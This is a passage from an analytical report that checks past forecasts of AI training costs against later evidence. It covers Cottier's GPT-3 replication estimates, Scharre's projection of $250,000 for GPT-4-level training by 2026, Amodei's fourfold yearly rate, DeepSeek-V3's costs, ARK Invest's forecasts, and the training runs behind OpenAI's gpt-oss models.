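Only the best laboratories could meet the requirements in the first row. Cottier thought a start-up could meet those in the second if it had at least $10 million in capital and four engineers, each with a year's experience of models with billions of parameters. Overall, Cottier estimated that only the top three to seven laboratories could have retrained GPT-3 with about $2 million ($0.5 million to $5 million), but that four people with a combined two years' experience of such models could have done it with about $10 million ($3 million to $30 million).

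The cheaper recipe needs a third of the computation and, because B is proportional to Q, a third of each budget. The four people with modest experience therefore need about $3.3 million instead of $10 million, close to the mid-size firm's $3 million. They might also need less skill, because the smaller model is easier to split across chips.

The model's measure of skill partly reflects wealth. U / (K × D) changes by a factor of about nine between the first row and the last, and D, the price paid for hardware, accounts for a factor of two. A team gets the lowest price by owning a cluster, which costs millions of dollars up front regardless of what its members know.

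EleutherAI's record also suggests that a small team could be as efficient as a large laboratory. The GPT-NeoX team reached a utilisation of about 38% and used a third of its total compute on preliminary work, which makes K equal to 1.5. U / K is then 0.25, the value in the table's top row. Two people did most of the work. One of them, Stella Biderman, told Cottier that the team had already trained several smaller models and had probably been a bit lucky. This single case fits Cottier's view that access to computation was the main obstacle and expertise the second.

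It is less clear how much more computation cost than staff. In 2022 Cottier estimated that a typical GPT-3-like project spent 16 times as much on computation as on salaries, which makes salaries about 6% of the total. In the 2024 study, which covered both GPT-3 and OPT-175B, Cottier and colleagues found that research staff made up 19% to 33% of the cost, even excluding equity. The later study is more detailed and deserves more weight.

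### The forecast for August 2024

About ten actors had trained GPT-3-like models by August 2022. A cheaper recipe had since cut the cost threefold. Because far more organisations have a little money than a lot, Cottier expected this to let about ten times as many afford the model, adding about 100 actors by August 2024. Cottier then lowered that figure to about 20 to allow for the shortage of skilled people.

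The weak part of the estimate is the assumption that a threefold cut in cost gives ten times as many actors. This holds only if the number of organisations able to spend a given sum falls roughly with the square of that sum. If the number fell in simple proportion, the same cut would give three times as many actors, or about 30. Cottier offered the tenfold figure as a rough heuristic, and also relied on intuition to reduce the estimate from 100 to 20.

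The forecast is hard to check because the best records count models, not developers. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) identified 81 models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP by the spring of 2024, and another 86 that may have exceeded that threshold. In October 2024, two months after the forecast's deadline, Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) listed 127 such models and 94 unconfirmed ones. Many came from the same few companies, and Meta alone had released a dozen by April 2024.

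We can roughly estimate the number of developers from a different dataset. Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, counted 418 general-purpose AI models of all sizes from just over 160 organisations by early 2025, or about 2.6 models each. Of the 221 models on Epoch AI's list, 198 were language models. If their developers also averaged 2.6 models, there were about 75 developers, or about 45 if only the confirmed models count. Subtracting the ten developers from before August 2022 leaves roughly 35 to 65 new actors.

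The forecast of 20 was too low and the forecast of 100 was too high. If the true number were 45, which is inside the range, both would be wrong by the same factor. The ratio of 2.6 probably makes the higher forecast look more accurate than it was, because large training runs are more concentrated in a few rich companies than small ones are. Counting secret models would raise the number, but on balance the forecast that allowed for skill looks slightly closer.

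Cottier's finding about the kinds of actor held up better than either number. Rahman and colleagues attributed 71 of the 81 models in the spring 2024 count to industry, six to companies and universities working together, two to universities alone and two to government institutions. They also estimated that 10²³ FLOP cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more at December 2023 cloud prices, which was still more than the $100,000 assumed here for a university group.

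Exceeding 10²³ FLOP has since become a poor sign that a model matches GPT-3's ability. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) put at least 324 models above that line by May 2025. Many developers now cross it by training small models for a long time, because small models are cheap to run. *ÜberWeb* (2026) lists one, LFM-2.5-1.2B, that has 1.2 billion parameters and took 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP to train. A developer that used better data to match GPT-3 with less than 10²³ FLOP would not appear in the count.

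Any such count also leaves out organisations that could have trained a model but had no reason to. After Meta and the BLOOM project released their models in 2022, a group that wanted something like GPT-3 could download one. Cottier estimated that running BLOOM for a day on rented machines cost $240 and produced 150 million words, and that hundreds to thousands of people had the resources and skill to run such a model themselves. By spring 2024, according to Rahman and colleagues, 38 of the 81 large models were free to download.

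## GPT-4: the 2024 projection of $250,000 by 2026

In a study published in March 2024, Scharre projected the cost of training a model as capable as GPT-4, whereas Cottier had forecast how many actors would train a model like GPT-3. Scharre took $50 million as the cost of GPT-4's final training run in 2022 and projected that an equally capable model would cost $4 million to train in 2024 and $250,000 in 2026. The affordability dates calculated above for a GPT-4-level model use the same inputs, so any weakness in the projection also affects them.

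### From three inputs to a price

| Input | Central estimate | Interval | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of GPT-4's final run | $50 million | $30–90 million (90%) | An Epoch AI estimate, with training compute of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Doubling time of hardware price-performance | 2.1 years | 1.6–2.91 years (95%) | 47 AI chips from 2010 to 2023 |
| Algorithmic halving time | 8.4 months | 5.3–13 months (95%) | An early version of Epoch AI's study of language models |

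Together, the two trends halve the price every 6.3 months. Over two years the price falls 14-fold, to $3.6 million, which Scharre rounds to $4 million. Over four years it falls 197-fold, to $254,000.

The price falls nearly fourfold in twelve months, so it varies widely within 2026. If the fall began in January 2022, the price was already $254,000 in January 2026 and is about $75,000 by December. If it began in August 2022, when OpenAI finished training GPT-4, the price was still about $550,000 in January 2026 and reached $254,000 in August.

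In the executive summary, Scharre puts the fall in price over five years at roughly "a factor of 1,000", but the inputs give about 740. At that rate, the price would reach a thousandth of the original after five years and three months, only three months later.

Meanwhile, new frontier models get more expensive. Scharre estimates that the training compute of the largest models doubles every 7.0 months and that, after accounting for cheaper hardware, their cost doubles every 9.7 months (95% interval 7.3 to 13.5). At that rate, a frontier model of 2026 would cost $1.5 billion. Matching it would cost $30 million in 2029 and $2 million in 2031.

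By the same formula, a state with $50 million could match that 2026 model in mid-2028, a mid-size firm in September 2030, a university group in April 2033 and an individual around the beginning of 2035. The university group waits more than seven years, up from less than five for GPT-4, because its budget stays the same while the starting price has risen thirtyfold. On these trends, a frontier model that arrives one year later becomes affordable about 20 months later.

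### The range around $250,000

Scharre shades the uncertainty on a chart but gives no range for the $250,000 figure. In the earlier fast case, where costs fall 7.4-fold a year, the 2026 price is about $17,000. In the slow case, where costs fall 2.4-fold a year, it is $1.5 million. In that case, the date when an individual could afford to train the model moves from September 2031 to April 2032 if costs began falling in August 2022.

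Each trend has about a 2.5% chance of being faster than its interval allows. If the two errors are independent, the chance that both trends are faster than their intervals allow is about one in 1,600. To account for this, Scharre combines the errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, the usual rule for independent errors.

The rule is easiest to apply in powers of ten, because rates in that form can be added. Better algorithms cut the price by 0.430 powers of ten a year and better hardware by 0.143, a total of 0.573. At the fast ends of the intervals, the two rates are higher by 0.252 and 0.045. Simple addition raises the total by 0.297, which gives the 7.4-fold yearly fall. The rule raises it by 0.256, which gives a 6.7-fold fall. At the slow ends, the rule gives a 2.6-fold fall instead of 2.4-fold.

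The 2026 price then lies between about $24,000 and $1.1 million, and the dates are:

| Actor | Fast (6.7-fold a year) | Baseline (3.7-fold) | Slow (2.6-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-size firm | June 2023 | February 2024 | December 2024 |
| University group | April 2025 | September 2026 | June 2028 |
| Individual | June 2026 | June 2028 | November 2030 |

The range for an individual shrinks from about five and a half years to four and a half. Nearly all of the remaining range comes from uncertainty about the algorithmic trend. Even if the hardware trend were known exactly, costs could still fall anywhere from 2.6-fold to 6.7-fold a year.

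The errors may not be independent, though. Scharre suggests that algorithms may improve quickly partly because compute is growing, which lets researchers see sooner whether an idea works. If so, faster or slower chip progress would move both trends in the same direction, and the true range would be closer to the wide one.

### What GPT-4 cost in the first place

OpenAI has never published an itemised cost for GPT-4. Estimates run from $30 million to half a billion dollars, mostly because they count different things. Each one moves the dates for firms, university groups and individuals by the same number of months:

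| Starting cost | What it covers | Effect on the dates |
|---|---|---|
| $30 million | Final run, low end of Epoch AI's interval | 5 months earlier |
| $40 million | Final run, counting the hardware's lost value and electricity | 2 months earlier |
| $50 million | Final run, Scharre's baseline | None |
| $90 million | Final run, high end of Epoch AI's interval | 5 months later |
| "More than" $100 million | Not specified | At least 6 months later |
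| $140–190 million | Whole project, with hardware charged by use | 9 to 12 months later |
| $500 million | Whole project, with the hardware bought outright | 21 months later |

The figure of "more than" $100 million comes from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Meyer (2024), in *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear*, calls it vague, and Scharre notes that it may include earlier experiments. Cottier and colleagues found that hardware made up 47% to 64% of the total cost of the projects they examined, so their estimate of $90 million for GPT-4's hardware implies a total of $140 million to $190 million, which is consistent with Altman's figure. He was therefore probably describing the whole project, while the lower estimates describe the final run.

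The half-billion figure draws on leaked accounts in which OpenAI projected spending $416 million on computing and data and $89 million on staff in 2022. It includes the full price of the machines, which a developer replicating the model later can avoid by renting.

Newer evidence suggests that experiments can cost far more than the final training run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that final runs took up 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development computing budget in 2024, 12.3% of Z.ai's and 22.6% of MiniMax's. The figures for Z.ai and MiniMax, both Chinese developers, come from their stock-market filings. If a follower's total computing bill were also four to ten times that of its final run, the date when it could afford to train the model would be 14 to 21 months later.

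That is probably too pessimistic for a group that only wants to match an old model, because the three companies' budgets also paid for basic research and unreleased models. Denain and Wu expect followers to need fewer experiments, since they can learn from publications, study a finished model's behaviour or train on its outputs. MiniMax's higher share fits that expectation but Z.ai's does not, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

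### Actors cut off from new chips

In October 2022 the United States banned exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, and tightened the rules a year later. Officials said they would keep the performance limit fixed as chips improved. Scharre therefore modelled an actor limited to the chips of 2020, the year Nvidia released the A100, but able to use every new algorithm.

This actor pays about twice the normal price for a frontier training run in 2022, or $100 million for GPT-4. It pays nearly four times the normal price in 2024 and ten times in 2027. Scharre concludes that such an actor can't keep up with the frontier but can match past frontier models after only two to three years.

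That lag follows from the two trends. Hardware price-performance doubles every 25.2 months, while algorithmic progress halves the compute needed every 8.4 months, or three times as fast. One year of algorithmic progress therefore makes up for three years without better chips. If the actor spends as much as the original developer did, its lag is a third of the time between 2020 and the model's release. That is eight months for a model from 2022, two years for one from 2026 and three years for one from 2029. "Two to three years" is therefore right for frontier models from 2026 to 2029, and the lag keeps growing for later models.

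With a fixed budget the delay also depends on how far the price has to fall. For a GPT-4-level model:

| Actor | With new chips | With 2020 chips | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | January 2022 | September 2022 | 8 months |
| Mid-size firm | February 2024 | July 2025 | 17 months |
| University group | September 2026 | December 2028 | 27 months |
| Individual | June 2028 | April 2031 | 34 months |

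Some of Scharre's prices for these actors are too low. Scharre projects that the price of a 2026 frontier model will fall from more than $10 billion to around $50 million in 2030, and that of a 2028 model from $120 billion to $600 million by 2032, and attributes both falls entirely to algorithms. But four years of algorithmic progress cuts the price only about 52-fold, which gives roughly $210 million and $2.3 billion. The formula gives the published figures if the actor's chips also improve. With the correction, the actor reaches each published price about 16 months later. The $7 million price for matching GPT-4 in 2024 with algorithms alone is also too low, because it starts from $50 million instead of these actors' initial price of $100 million. Starting from $100 million gives about $14 million.

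No large developer has faced restrictions this complete. Chinese firms bought A100s before the ban and also bought about 100,000 A800s and H800s, which Nvidia made to comply with the first set of rules. Others smuggled chips or rented them through cloud providers, and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC began producing more advanced chips of its own. Scharre calls the projected costs an upper bound but warns that they omit the engineering difficulty of running so many old chips together.

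The gap between the two countries' best models has turned out to be small. According to The AI Track's *Stanford AI Index 2026 Finds Faster AI Progress, Bigger Costs*, Anthropic's leading model was only 2.7% ahead of its Chinese rivals as of March 2026. The United Nations University describes the gap as essentially closed. A difference in scores can't be converted directly into years, but such a small one makes a lag of two or three years seem unlikely. Chinese developers had better chips than Scharre's scenario allows, and some also learned from American models. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from its model Claude for distillation. The table's delays are therefore best treated as the longest that chip controls could achieve if algorithms kept spreading freely.

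### If chips stall or laboratories keep their methods secret

Scharre warns that hardware may stop improving. According to one physics-based analysis, GPU progress will end between 2027 and 2035, as transistors shrink towards the size of a single silicon atom. This would barely change when an individual could afford to match GPT-4, because most of the fall in price comes before then. If chips stopped improving at the start of 2027, the earliest date in that range, the date would move from June to December 2028. For the projected frontier model of 2026, the delay would be more than two and a half years, from the beginning of 2035 to the autumn of 2037.

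Secrecy is a bigger threat to the GPT-4 dates. Scharre observes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already begun to withhold details of their best models. Suppose that, starting in January 2024, this had doubled the halving time for everyone else to 16.8 months. The date for a university group would then move from September 2026 to May 2028, and for an individual from June 2028 to February 2031.

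In Scharre's account, secrecy has limits because outsiders can still improve algorithms by working on small models, as the contributors to modded-nanogpt later did, and because details of large models leak. According to a 2023 leak, GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion parameters and was trained on some 13 trillion tokens with around 25,000 chips.

A falling price also makes it more likely that someone who can afford to train a model will release it openly. Scharre counts 14 months from GPT-3 to an open equivalent, and seven from GPT-3.5 to Meta's roughly comparable Llama 2.

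### What frontier models cost from 2024 to 2026

The projected $1.5 billion for a 2026 frontier model can now be compared with estimates of what developers spent. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained in 2024, used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The geometric midpoints of those ranges imply a rough total of $390 million, while the low ends give $130 million and the high ends $1.2 billion.

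The figure for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025, is firmer. Epoch AI estimates that training took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million, and it gets the same cost whether it uses rental prices or the hardware's lost value plus electricity. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the most expensive known run in Epoch AI's database up to July 2026. The record was still in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4.

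| Model | Scharre's projection for that year | Same growth, counted from GPT-4's release | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (trained 2024, released early 2025) | $280 million | $260 million | $390 million |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | $650 million | $370 million | $490 million |
| Costliest known run by July 2026 | $1.5 billion | $870 million | Hundreds of millions |

The projection was somewhat low for 2024, somewhat high for 2025 and about three times too high for 2026. Much of the later error comes from the starting date. Scharre in effect counts from January 2022, but Epoch AI's database dates models by publication, and OpenAI published GPT-4 in March 2023. The third column of the table applies the same growth from March 2023. From that start, both 2025 models cost more than projected, and only the 2026 projection is too high.

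Cottier and colleagues counted from publication and came closer. They found growth of 2.4-fold a year, almost the same as Scharre's figure, and projected a billion-dollar run by the start of 2027. Their trend gives about $460 million for January 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was much further off. As Meyer reports, Amodei suggested in August 2023 that models costing over $1 billion would appear in 2024 and that a $10 billion model was possible by 2025.

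The remaining gap in 2026 could mean that growth has slowed. Scharre also modelled a gradual slowdown, in which the cost's doubling time lengthens by a month and a half each year, and projected a cost of about $720 million for 2026. GPT-4 was also an unusual starting point because it used ten times the compute of a typical large model of its time.

But the record may be incomplete, because developers rarely disclose what they spend. The largest developers could afford a $1.5 billion run. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

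If the most expensive frontier model of 2026 cost $500 million to train instead of $1.5 billion, matching it would cost about $10 million in 2029 and $700,000 in 2031 at the baseline rate. Every date given above for matching a 2026 frontier model would come 10 months earlier, so a mid-size firm could afford it in late 2029 and an individual in early 2034.

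## The industry claim that costs fall about fourfold a year

Scharre derived a 3.7-fold yearly fall in cost from public data on chips and language models. Amodei, who heads a frontier laboratory and also sees private data, guessed in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025 that the cost of training a model of fixed ability was falling "maybe ~4x/year". He was responding to DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose cheap new models had just set off a 17% drop in Nvidia's share price.

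Amodei describes progress as a curve that relates the cost of training a model to what the model can do. In his illustration, a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. An invention that doubles efficiency shifts the whole curve, so the 40% model costs $5 million instead of $10 million. He says every frontier company regularly finds such gains, often of about 1.2-fold, sometimes twofold and very occasionally tenfold. About eight 1.2-fold gains, or two twofold gains, would cut the cost fourfold.

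He says companies spend even more on the next model despite the savings, because a smarter model is worth so much. According to Epoch AI's trend page, updated in November 2026, frontier training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year. If each dollar also buys four times as much effective training each year, the leaders' training runs become 14 times as effective annually, while those of a university group with a fixed budget become only four times as effective.

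### What the fourfold figure includes

Amodei starts from a 2020 paper by his team at OpenAI, which put algorithmic progress at 1.68-fold a year. At that rate, the compute needed to reach a given performance halves every 16 months, about half as fast as the baseline's 8.4 months. He raises the figure to fourfold a year because progress has probably sped up and because the older figure left out improvements in hardware and in how efficiently a model runs on it.

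His fourfold rate seems to cover everything that lowers the price, as the baseline does, because he lists new chips among the things that shift the curve and later calls the rate a trend in cost. If hardware contributes the baseline's 1.4-fold, methods contribute 2.9-fold, a halving every 7.9 months. But his wording leaves some doubt, and if he meant methods alone, adding hardware would make the total 5.6-fold.

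| Yearly fall | Where the rate comes from | Mid-size firm | University group | Individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3-fold | The 2020 rate plus better hardware | April 2025 | April 2029 | January 2032 |
| 3.7-fold | Baseline | February 2024 | September 2026 | June 2028 |
| 4-fold | Amodei, hardware included | January 2024 | June 2026 | February 2028 |
| 5.6-fold | Amodei, hardware added on top | August 2023 | August 2025 | December 2026 |

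On the likelier reading, Amodei's rate moves the baseline dates by four months at most. This agreement only weakly supports the baseline, because he offers no calculation and may have drawn on the same research. Scharre's algorithmic rate comes from an Epoch AI study, and Josephson (2025) notes in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that Amodei cites Epoch AI's work.

### What DeepSeek-V3 cost

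DeepSeek released V3, an open-weight model, in December 2024. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company gave an unusually full account of the training run:

| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer documents | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
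| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The $5.6 million is an estimate of what DeepSeek's training run would have cost at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. The company used its own cluster of 2,048 chips. At the $3 an hour that Karpathy paid for H100s, the same run would cost $8.4 million. Buying the cluster at $30,000 a chip would cost about $61 million.

Much of the saving came from a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only a small part of the model, in V3's case 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters. By the 6 × *N* × *D* rule, the main training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers and arranged the work so that chips kept computing while they exchanged data. Josephson compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose final run took 30.84 million chip-hours on the more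 powerful H100, 11 times as many as V3 took.

The hours are plausible for a model of this kind. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard formulas to V3's published size and arrives at about 2.5 million chip-hours. Its cost estimate is only $2.9 million, which implies a price of about $1.16 an hour instead of $2. Amodei accepts DeepSeek's total. He points out, however, that outsiders can verify the model's size but not the number of tokens it was trained on, so the formulas can't confirm the hours.

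The dispute over the $5.6 million figure was mostly about what it leaves out. Bank of America called it "misleading" because it omits research, experiments and data, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. DeepSeek had stated these omissions right after giving the figure, so the complaint applies better to people who compared it with American companies' entire budgets. If V3's run made up the same share of research computing as the final runs that Denain and Wu examined, the computing budget behind it was $25 million to $58 million. Amodei cites unconfirmed reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, worth around $1 billion, and V3's cluster would be 4% of those chips.

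The $10,000 for post-training is the least representative part. DeepSeek used a model from its R1 series to teach V3 to reason, but the table omits the cost of training that teacher and seems to count only the final pass of post-training. *Olmo 3* (2025), a paper on an open model of the same name, describes testing four settings for one stage of post-training, each on 256 chips for 36 hours. Those tests took about 37,000 chip-hours, seven times V3's total for all of post-training. The paper reports elapsed time instead of a single dollar figure to give a more representative view of the resources needed.

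A follower who copies V3's published design can skip some of the omitted research but not all of the trial runs. Multiplying by three, the factor assumed earlier for a whole project, puts V3's cost at about $17 million.

### Whether V3 was on trend

Amodei argues that V3 was cheap, but not surprisingly so. He compares it with OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was trained 9 to 12 months before he wrote. With costs falling fourfold a year, he expects a model of the same quality to cost a quarter to a third as much by the time of V3. He also judges V3 to be worse than the American models by about a factor of two on the curve, meaning that half their computation would have been enough to reach its level. The two factors multiply to roughly eight, so a model like V3 could cost an eighth as much as the American ones and still be "on trend".

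The eightfold figure is somewhat too high by his own dates. He dates Sonnet 7 to 10 months before V3, and over that period a fourfold yearly rate lowers the cost only 2.2-fold to 3.2-fold. Doubling that to account for V3's lower ability gives a reduction of 4.5-fold to 6.3-fold.

Whether the actual gap was that large depends on Sonnet's cost, which Amodei gives only as "a few $10M's". We can reverse his calculation and ask what yearly fall each possible cost would imply, taking 8.5 months as the time between the two models:

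| Assumed cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Multiple of V3's cost | Yearly fall if V3 is worse by a factor of two | Yearly fall if V3 is as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 3.6 | 2.3-fold | 6-fold |
| $30 million | 5.4 | 4.0-fold | 11-fold |
| $50 million | 9.0 | 8.3-fold | 22-fold |

A cost of $30 million reproduces his rate almost exactly, but V3 would fit many other rates just as well. The judgement about V3's ability matters as much as its cost. DeepSeek reported that V3 performed comparably to Sonnet and GPT-4o on standard benchmarks. If those results reflect its true level, V3 was well ahead of the trend. Amodei counters that Sonnet was much better at real-world coding and ahead in many internal and external tests, though outsiders can't check the internal ones.

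He also had reasons to want V3 to fit the trend. DeepSeek competes with Anthropic, and he wrote the essay to argue for stronger controls on chip exports to China. A Chinese company that had broken the usual link between chips and model ability would have weakened that argument. He did praise DeepSeek's "genuine and impressive innovations" and accept its cost figure, but three of the inputs to his calculation (the fourfold rate, Sonnet's cost and the factor of two) are his own assertions.

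Soon afterwards he repeated to Jordan Schneider, host of the ChinaTalk podcast, that costs fall fourfold a year, "roughly that, give or take". He expected several companies to be able to produce models of V3's quality very cheaply. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model released in August 2025, fits that prediction. Training it took 2.1 million H100 hours, according to a table in *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026). At $2 an hour, that would cost $4.2 million.

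In February 2026 Amodei told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that the technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take a year or two. He was speaking about progress in general, not confirming or revising the fourfold rate.

### V3 against the 2024 projection

V3's $5.6 million is close to Scharre's $4 million for GPT-4-level training at the beginning of 2024. By December, however, the baseline price had fallen to $1.1 million, or $2.3 million if the fall began in August 2022. V3 cost between two and a half and five times that baseline.

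V3 is probably better than GPT-4, so its cost is an upper limit on what it cost to match GPT-4 at the time. V3 scored 88.5 on MMLU, and even on Amodei's less favourable view it came close to American models that had surpassed GPT-4. The limit is too high to show whether the projection was right. It is also above the $3 million assumed for a mid-size firm, so it does not confirm that such a firm could afford a GPT-4-level run in 2024.

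Comparing GPT-4 and V3 at rental prices supports a rate of three to four better than Amodei's own comparison does. Cottier and colleagues' $40 million for GPT-4 is an owner's cost, equivalent to about $80 million at rental prices. From GPT-4 in August 2022 to V3 in December 2024, the cost fell 14-fold, or 3.1-fold a year, even if V3 is no better than GPT-4. If V3's ability was worth 1.8 times as much computation as GPT-4's, a modest advantage to assume, the cost fell fourfold a year.

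### ARK Invest's forecasts

The American fund manager ARK Invest has published a similar rate for years. It sells funds that hold technology shares, so it benefits when investors expect rapid progress. Its headline claim in *The Cost of AI Training is Improving* (2020) was that the cost was improving at "50x the speed of Moore's Law". If Moore's law means a doubling every 18 months, the cost would halve every 11 days at that pace. ARK can't have meant that, and the slogan is not useful as a forecast.

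In 2023, ARK Invest made a version of this claim that is precise enough to check. In notes to a podcast about its annual report, it put the cost of training to GPT-3's level at $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 in 2022, and expected costs to keep falling 70% a year through 2030. That is a 3.3-fold fall each year. Eight more years at that rate would bring $450,000 down to about $30.

Both the starting price and the rate are questionable. The $450,000 is a price MosaicML quoted, not the cost of a finished run, and ARK calculated the rate as if the two prices were two years apart, when they were 28 months apart. Over 28 months, the decline is 63% a year. At that rate, the price would be about $155 in September 2030.

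ARK Invest later raised its estimate and now describes training costs as falling 75% a year, the same as Amodei's fourfold, with hardware and software each responsible for about half. In its 2024 forecast, hardware costs fall 53% a year and better algorithms cut the remaining cost by 47%, for a combined fall of 75%. The same forecast has training costs falling more than 40,000-fold between 2023 and 2030, but seven years at 75% would give only about 16,000-fold. ARK still estimated 75% in March 2026, according to ForkLog's *ARK Invest sees AI‑infrastructure outlays hitting $1.5trn by 2030*.

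GPT-2 offers the best later check on ARK's estimate because people have retrained it. The cost of training it fell about 60% a year from 2019 to 2026 and 76% a year from July 2024 to January 2026. ARK's 70–75% matches the recent period but is faster than the decline over the whole period. ARK's breakdown of the causes was less accurate. The price per operation fell only about 25% a year, less than half of ARK's 53% for hardware, while better code, methods and data produced nearly all of the recent decline. ARK's hardware figure refers to the cost of producing chips, and a chipmaker with few competitors need not pass that saving on to buyers.

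At ARK's rate of decline, 70% a year, the cost of training GPT-3 fell below an individual's $10,000 limit in November 2025 and reaches about $3,600 in September 2026. Such a price is conceivable, since Vergnes spent $998 on a model far better than GPT-2, but that model's CORE score alone doesn't show that it matches GPT-3. At GPT-2's long-run rate of decline, the cost fell below $10,000 in November 2026 and would reach about $300 in 2030. Either price would be trivial for all four classes of actor.

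### The price of using a model

Sam Altman wrote in his essay *Three Observations* that the price of using a given level of AI "falls about 10x every 12 months". This is the price users pay for each token they send or receive. People sometimes quote the rate as though it applied to training, which is a one-off cost for the developer.

Altman's own example does not fit his rule. In the passage that Willison quotes, the price per token falls about 150-fold from GPT-4 in early 2023 to GPT-4o in mid-2024. Over 15 months that is 55-fold a year. Amodei gives a much smaller fall for a similar period, from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Sonnet is the better model. Other estimates differ just as widely:

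| Who | What fell | Equivalent yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Price of Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared with GPT-4, 10-fold in 15 months | 6-fold |
| Altman | Rule of thumb for a given level of AI | 10-fold |
| ARK Invest | Cost of running models, 90% a year | 10-fold |
| ARK Invest, in ForkLog's 2026 report | Cost of running models that score above 50% on benchmarks, 95% a year | 20-fold |
| Altman | Price per token from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, 150-fold | 55-fold |

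Metatrends' *Big Ideas 2026*, a commentary on ARK's latest annual report, gives a one-year fall of 99%, or 100-fold, but also a drop from $3.50 to $0.32 per million tokens, which is only 11-fold. Such figures depend heavily on which models an analyst compares and what counts as the same level of performance.

Amodei notes that inventions that make training cheaper usually make models cheaper to run as well, and V3's mixture of experts does both. But prices to users also fall when companies accept lower profit margins or serve more customers with the same chips. Amodei told Schneider that Anthropic sometimes improves the efficiency of running its models by about 20% within a week.

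A small model trained for longer is cheaper to run than a larger one of equal ability, so a developer can lower the price of use by spending more on training. When a company expects billions of requests, the savings exceed the extra training cost. The price of use then falls quickly while the cost of training rises.

Applying Altman's tenfold rate to training would therefore give dates that are far too early. At that rate, a university group could have afforded a GPT-4-level run in September 2024 and an individual in September 2025. The run would have cost about $60,000 in December 2024, but V3 cost more than 90 times that. Even if V3's ability were worth ten times as much computation as GPT-4's, its cost would still be nine times what a tenfold yearly fall implies.

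## Models at GPT-4's level since 2025: what states, firms and universities have trained

DeepSeek-V3 cost too much to show whether the 2024 projection was right. Several cheaper models came out in 2025 and 2026, and their developers published the size of each training run and the model's test scores. We can use those figures to check which kinds of actor have trained a GPT-4-level model and how close anyone has come to the projected $250,000.

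For the costs below, we assume a price of $2 per H100-hour, the rate DeepSeek assumed for its own chips, unless the developer used another price. At $3, the rate Karpathy paid, the costs would be 50% higher. Where a developer gives only the number of operations, we assume 35% utilisation, as Epoch AI does. A run of 10²³ FLOP then takes about 80,000 H100-hours and costs $160,000.

### GPT-4's scores

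In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, 67.0% on HumanEval (short programming tasks) and 92.0% on GSM8K (school mathematics problems). GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, appeared that November. In its creators' tests, GPT-4 scored at most 39%, compared with 25% for guessing.

Most of the cheap models that now reach these scores are reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. GPT-4 wrote few or none. These steps take extra computation for every question, which the cost of training doesn't include. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, gets 85.3% on MMLU and 71.5% on the hardest part of GPQA at its highest reasoning setting, but 80.4% and 56.8% at its lowest. A developer can therefore match GPT-4 with a cheaper training run if users pay for longer answers.

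Developers have also had three years to collect training material that resembles these tests, so a small new model with the same scores as GPT-4 probably matches it less closely on other tasks.

### Firms

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released alongside gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, had the cheapest documented training run of any model that comes close to GPT-4. OpenAI reports that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100-hours and that gpt-oss-20b took "almost 10x fewer", which is slightly more than 210,000 hours, or about $420,000.

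The figure is plausible. At 35% utilisation, the chips would have performed about 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP, one-eightieth of the estimate for GPT-4. Each token passes through 3.6 billion of the model's 21 billion parameters, so that much compute would be enough to train it on 12 trillion tokens. This is consistent with OpenAI's statement that it trained the model on "trillions of tokens" of text.

Independent testing has confirmed that OpenAI's model performs well. *EngGPT2* (Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026) reports that it scored 94.5% on HumanEval, 93.3% on GSM8K and 89.6% on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU. The researchers were comparing it with their own model, which did worse, so they had no reason to overstate OpenAI's scores.

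But gpt-oss-20b is narrower than these numbers suggest. OpenAI notes that it lags on knowledge because it is small. On a translated version of MMLU, it scores 80.2% in French but 50.1% in Yoruba.

The $420,000 may also exclude part of the training cost. OpenAI gives the hours in its account of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It does not make clear whether they include a later stage that taught the model to reason, using methods similar to those behind its o3 model. OpenAI has not published the training data, so outsiders can't tell how much of it came from stronger OpenAI models.

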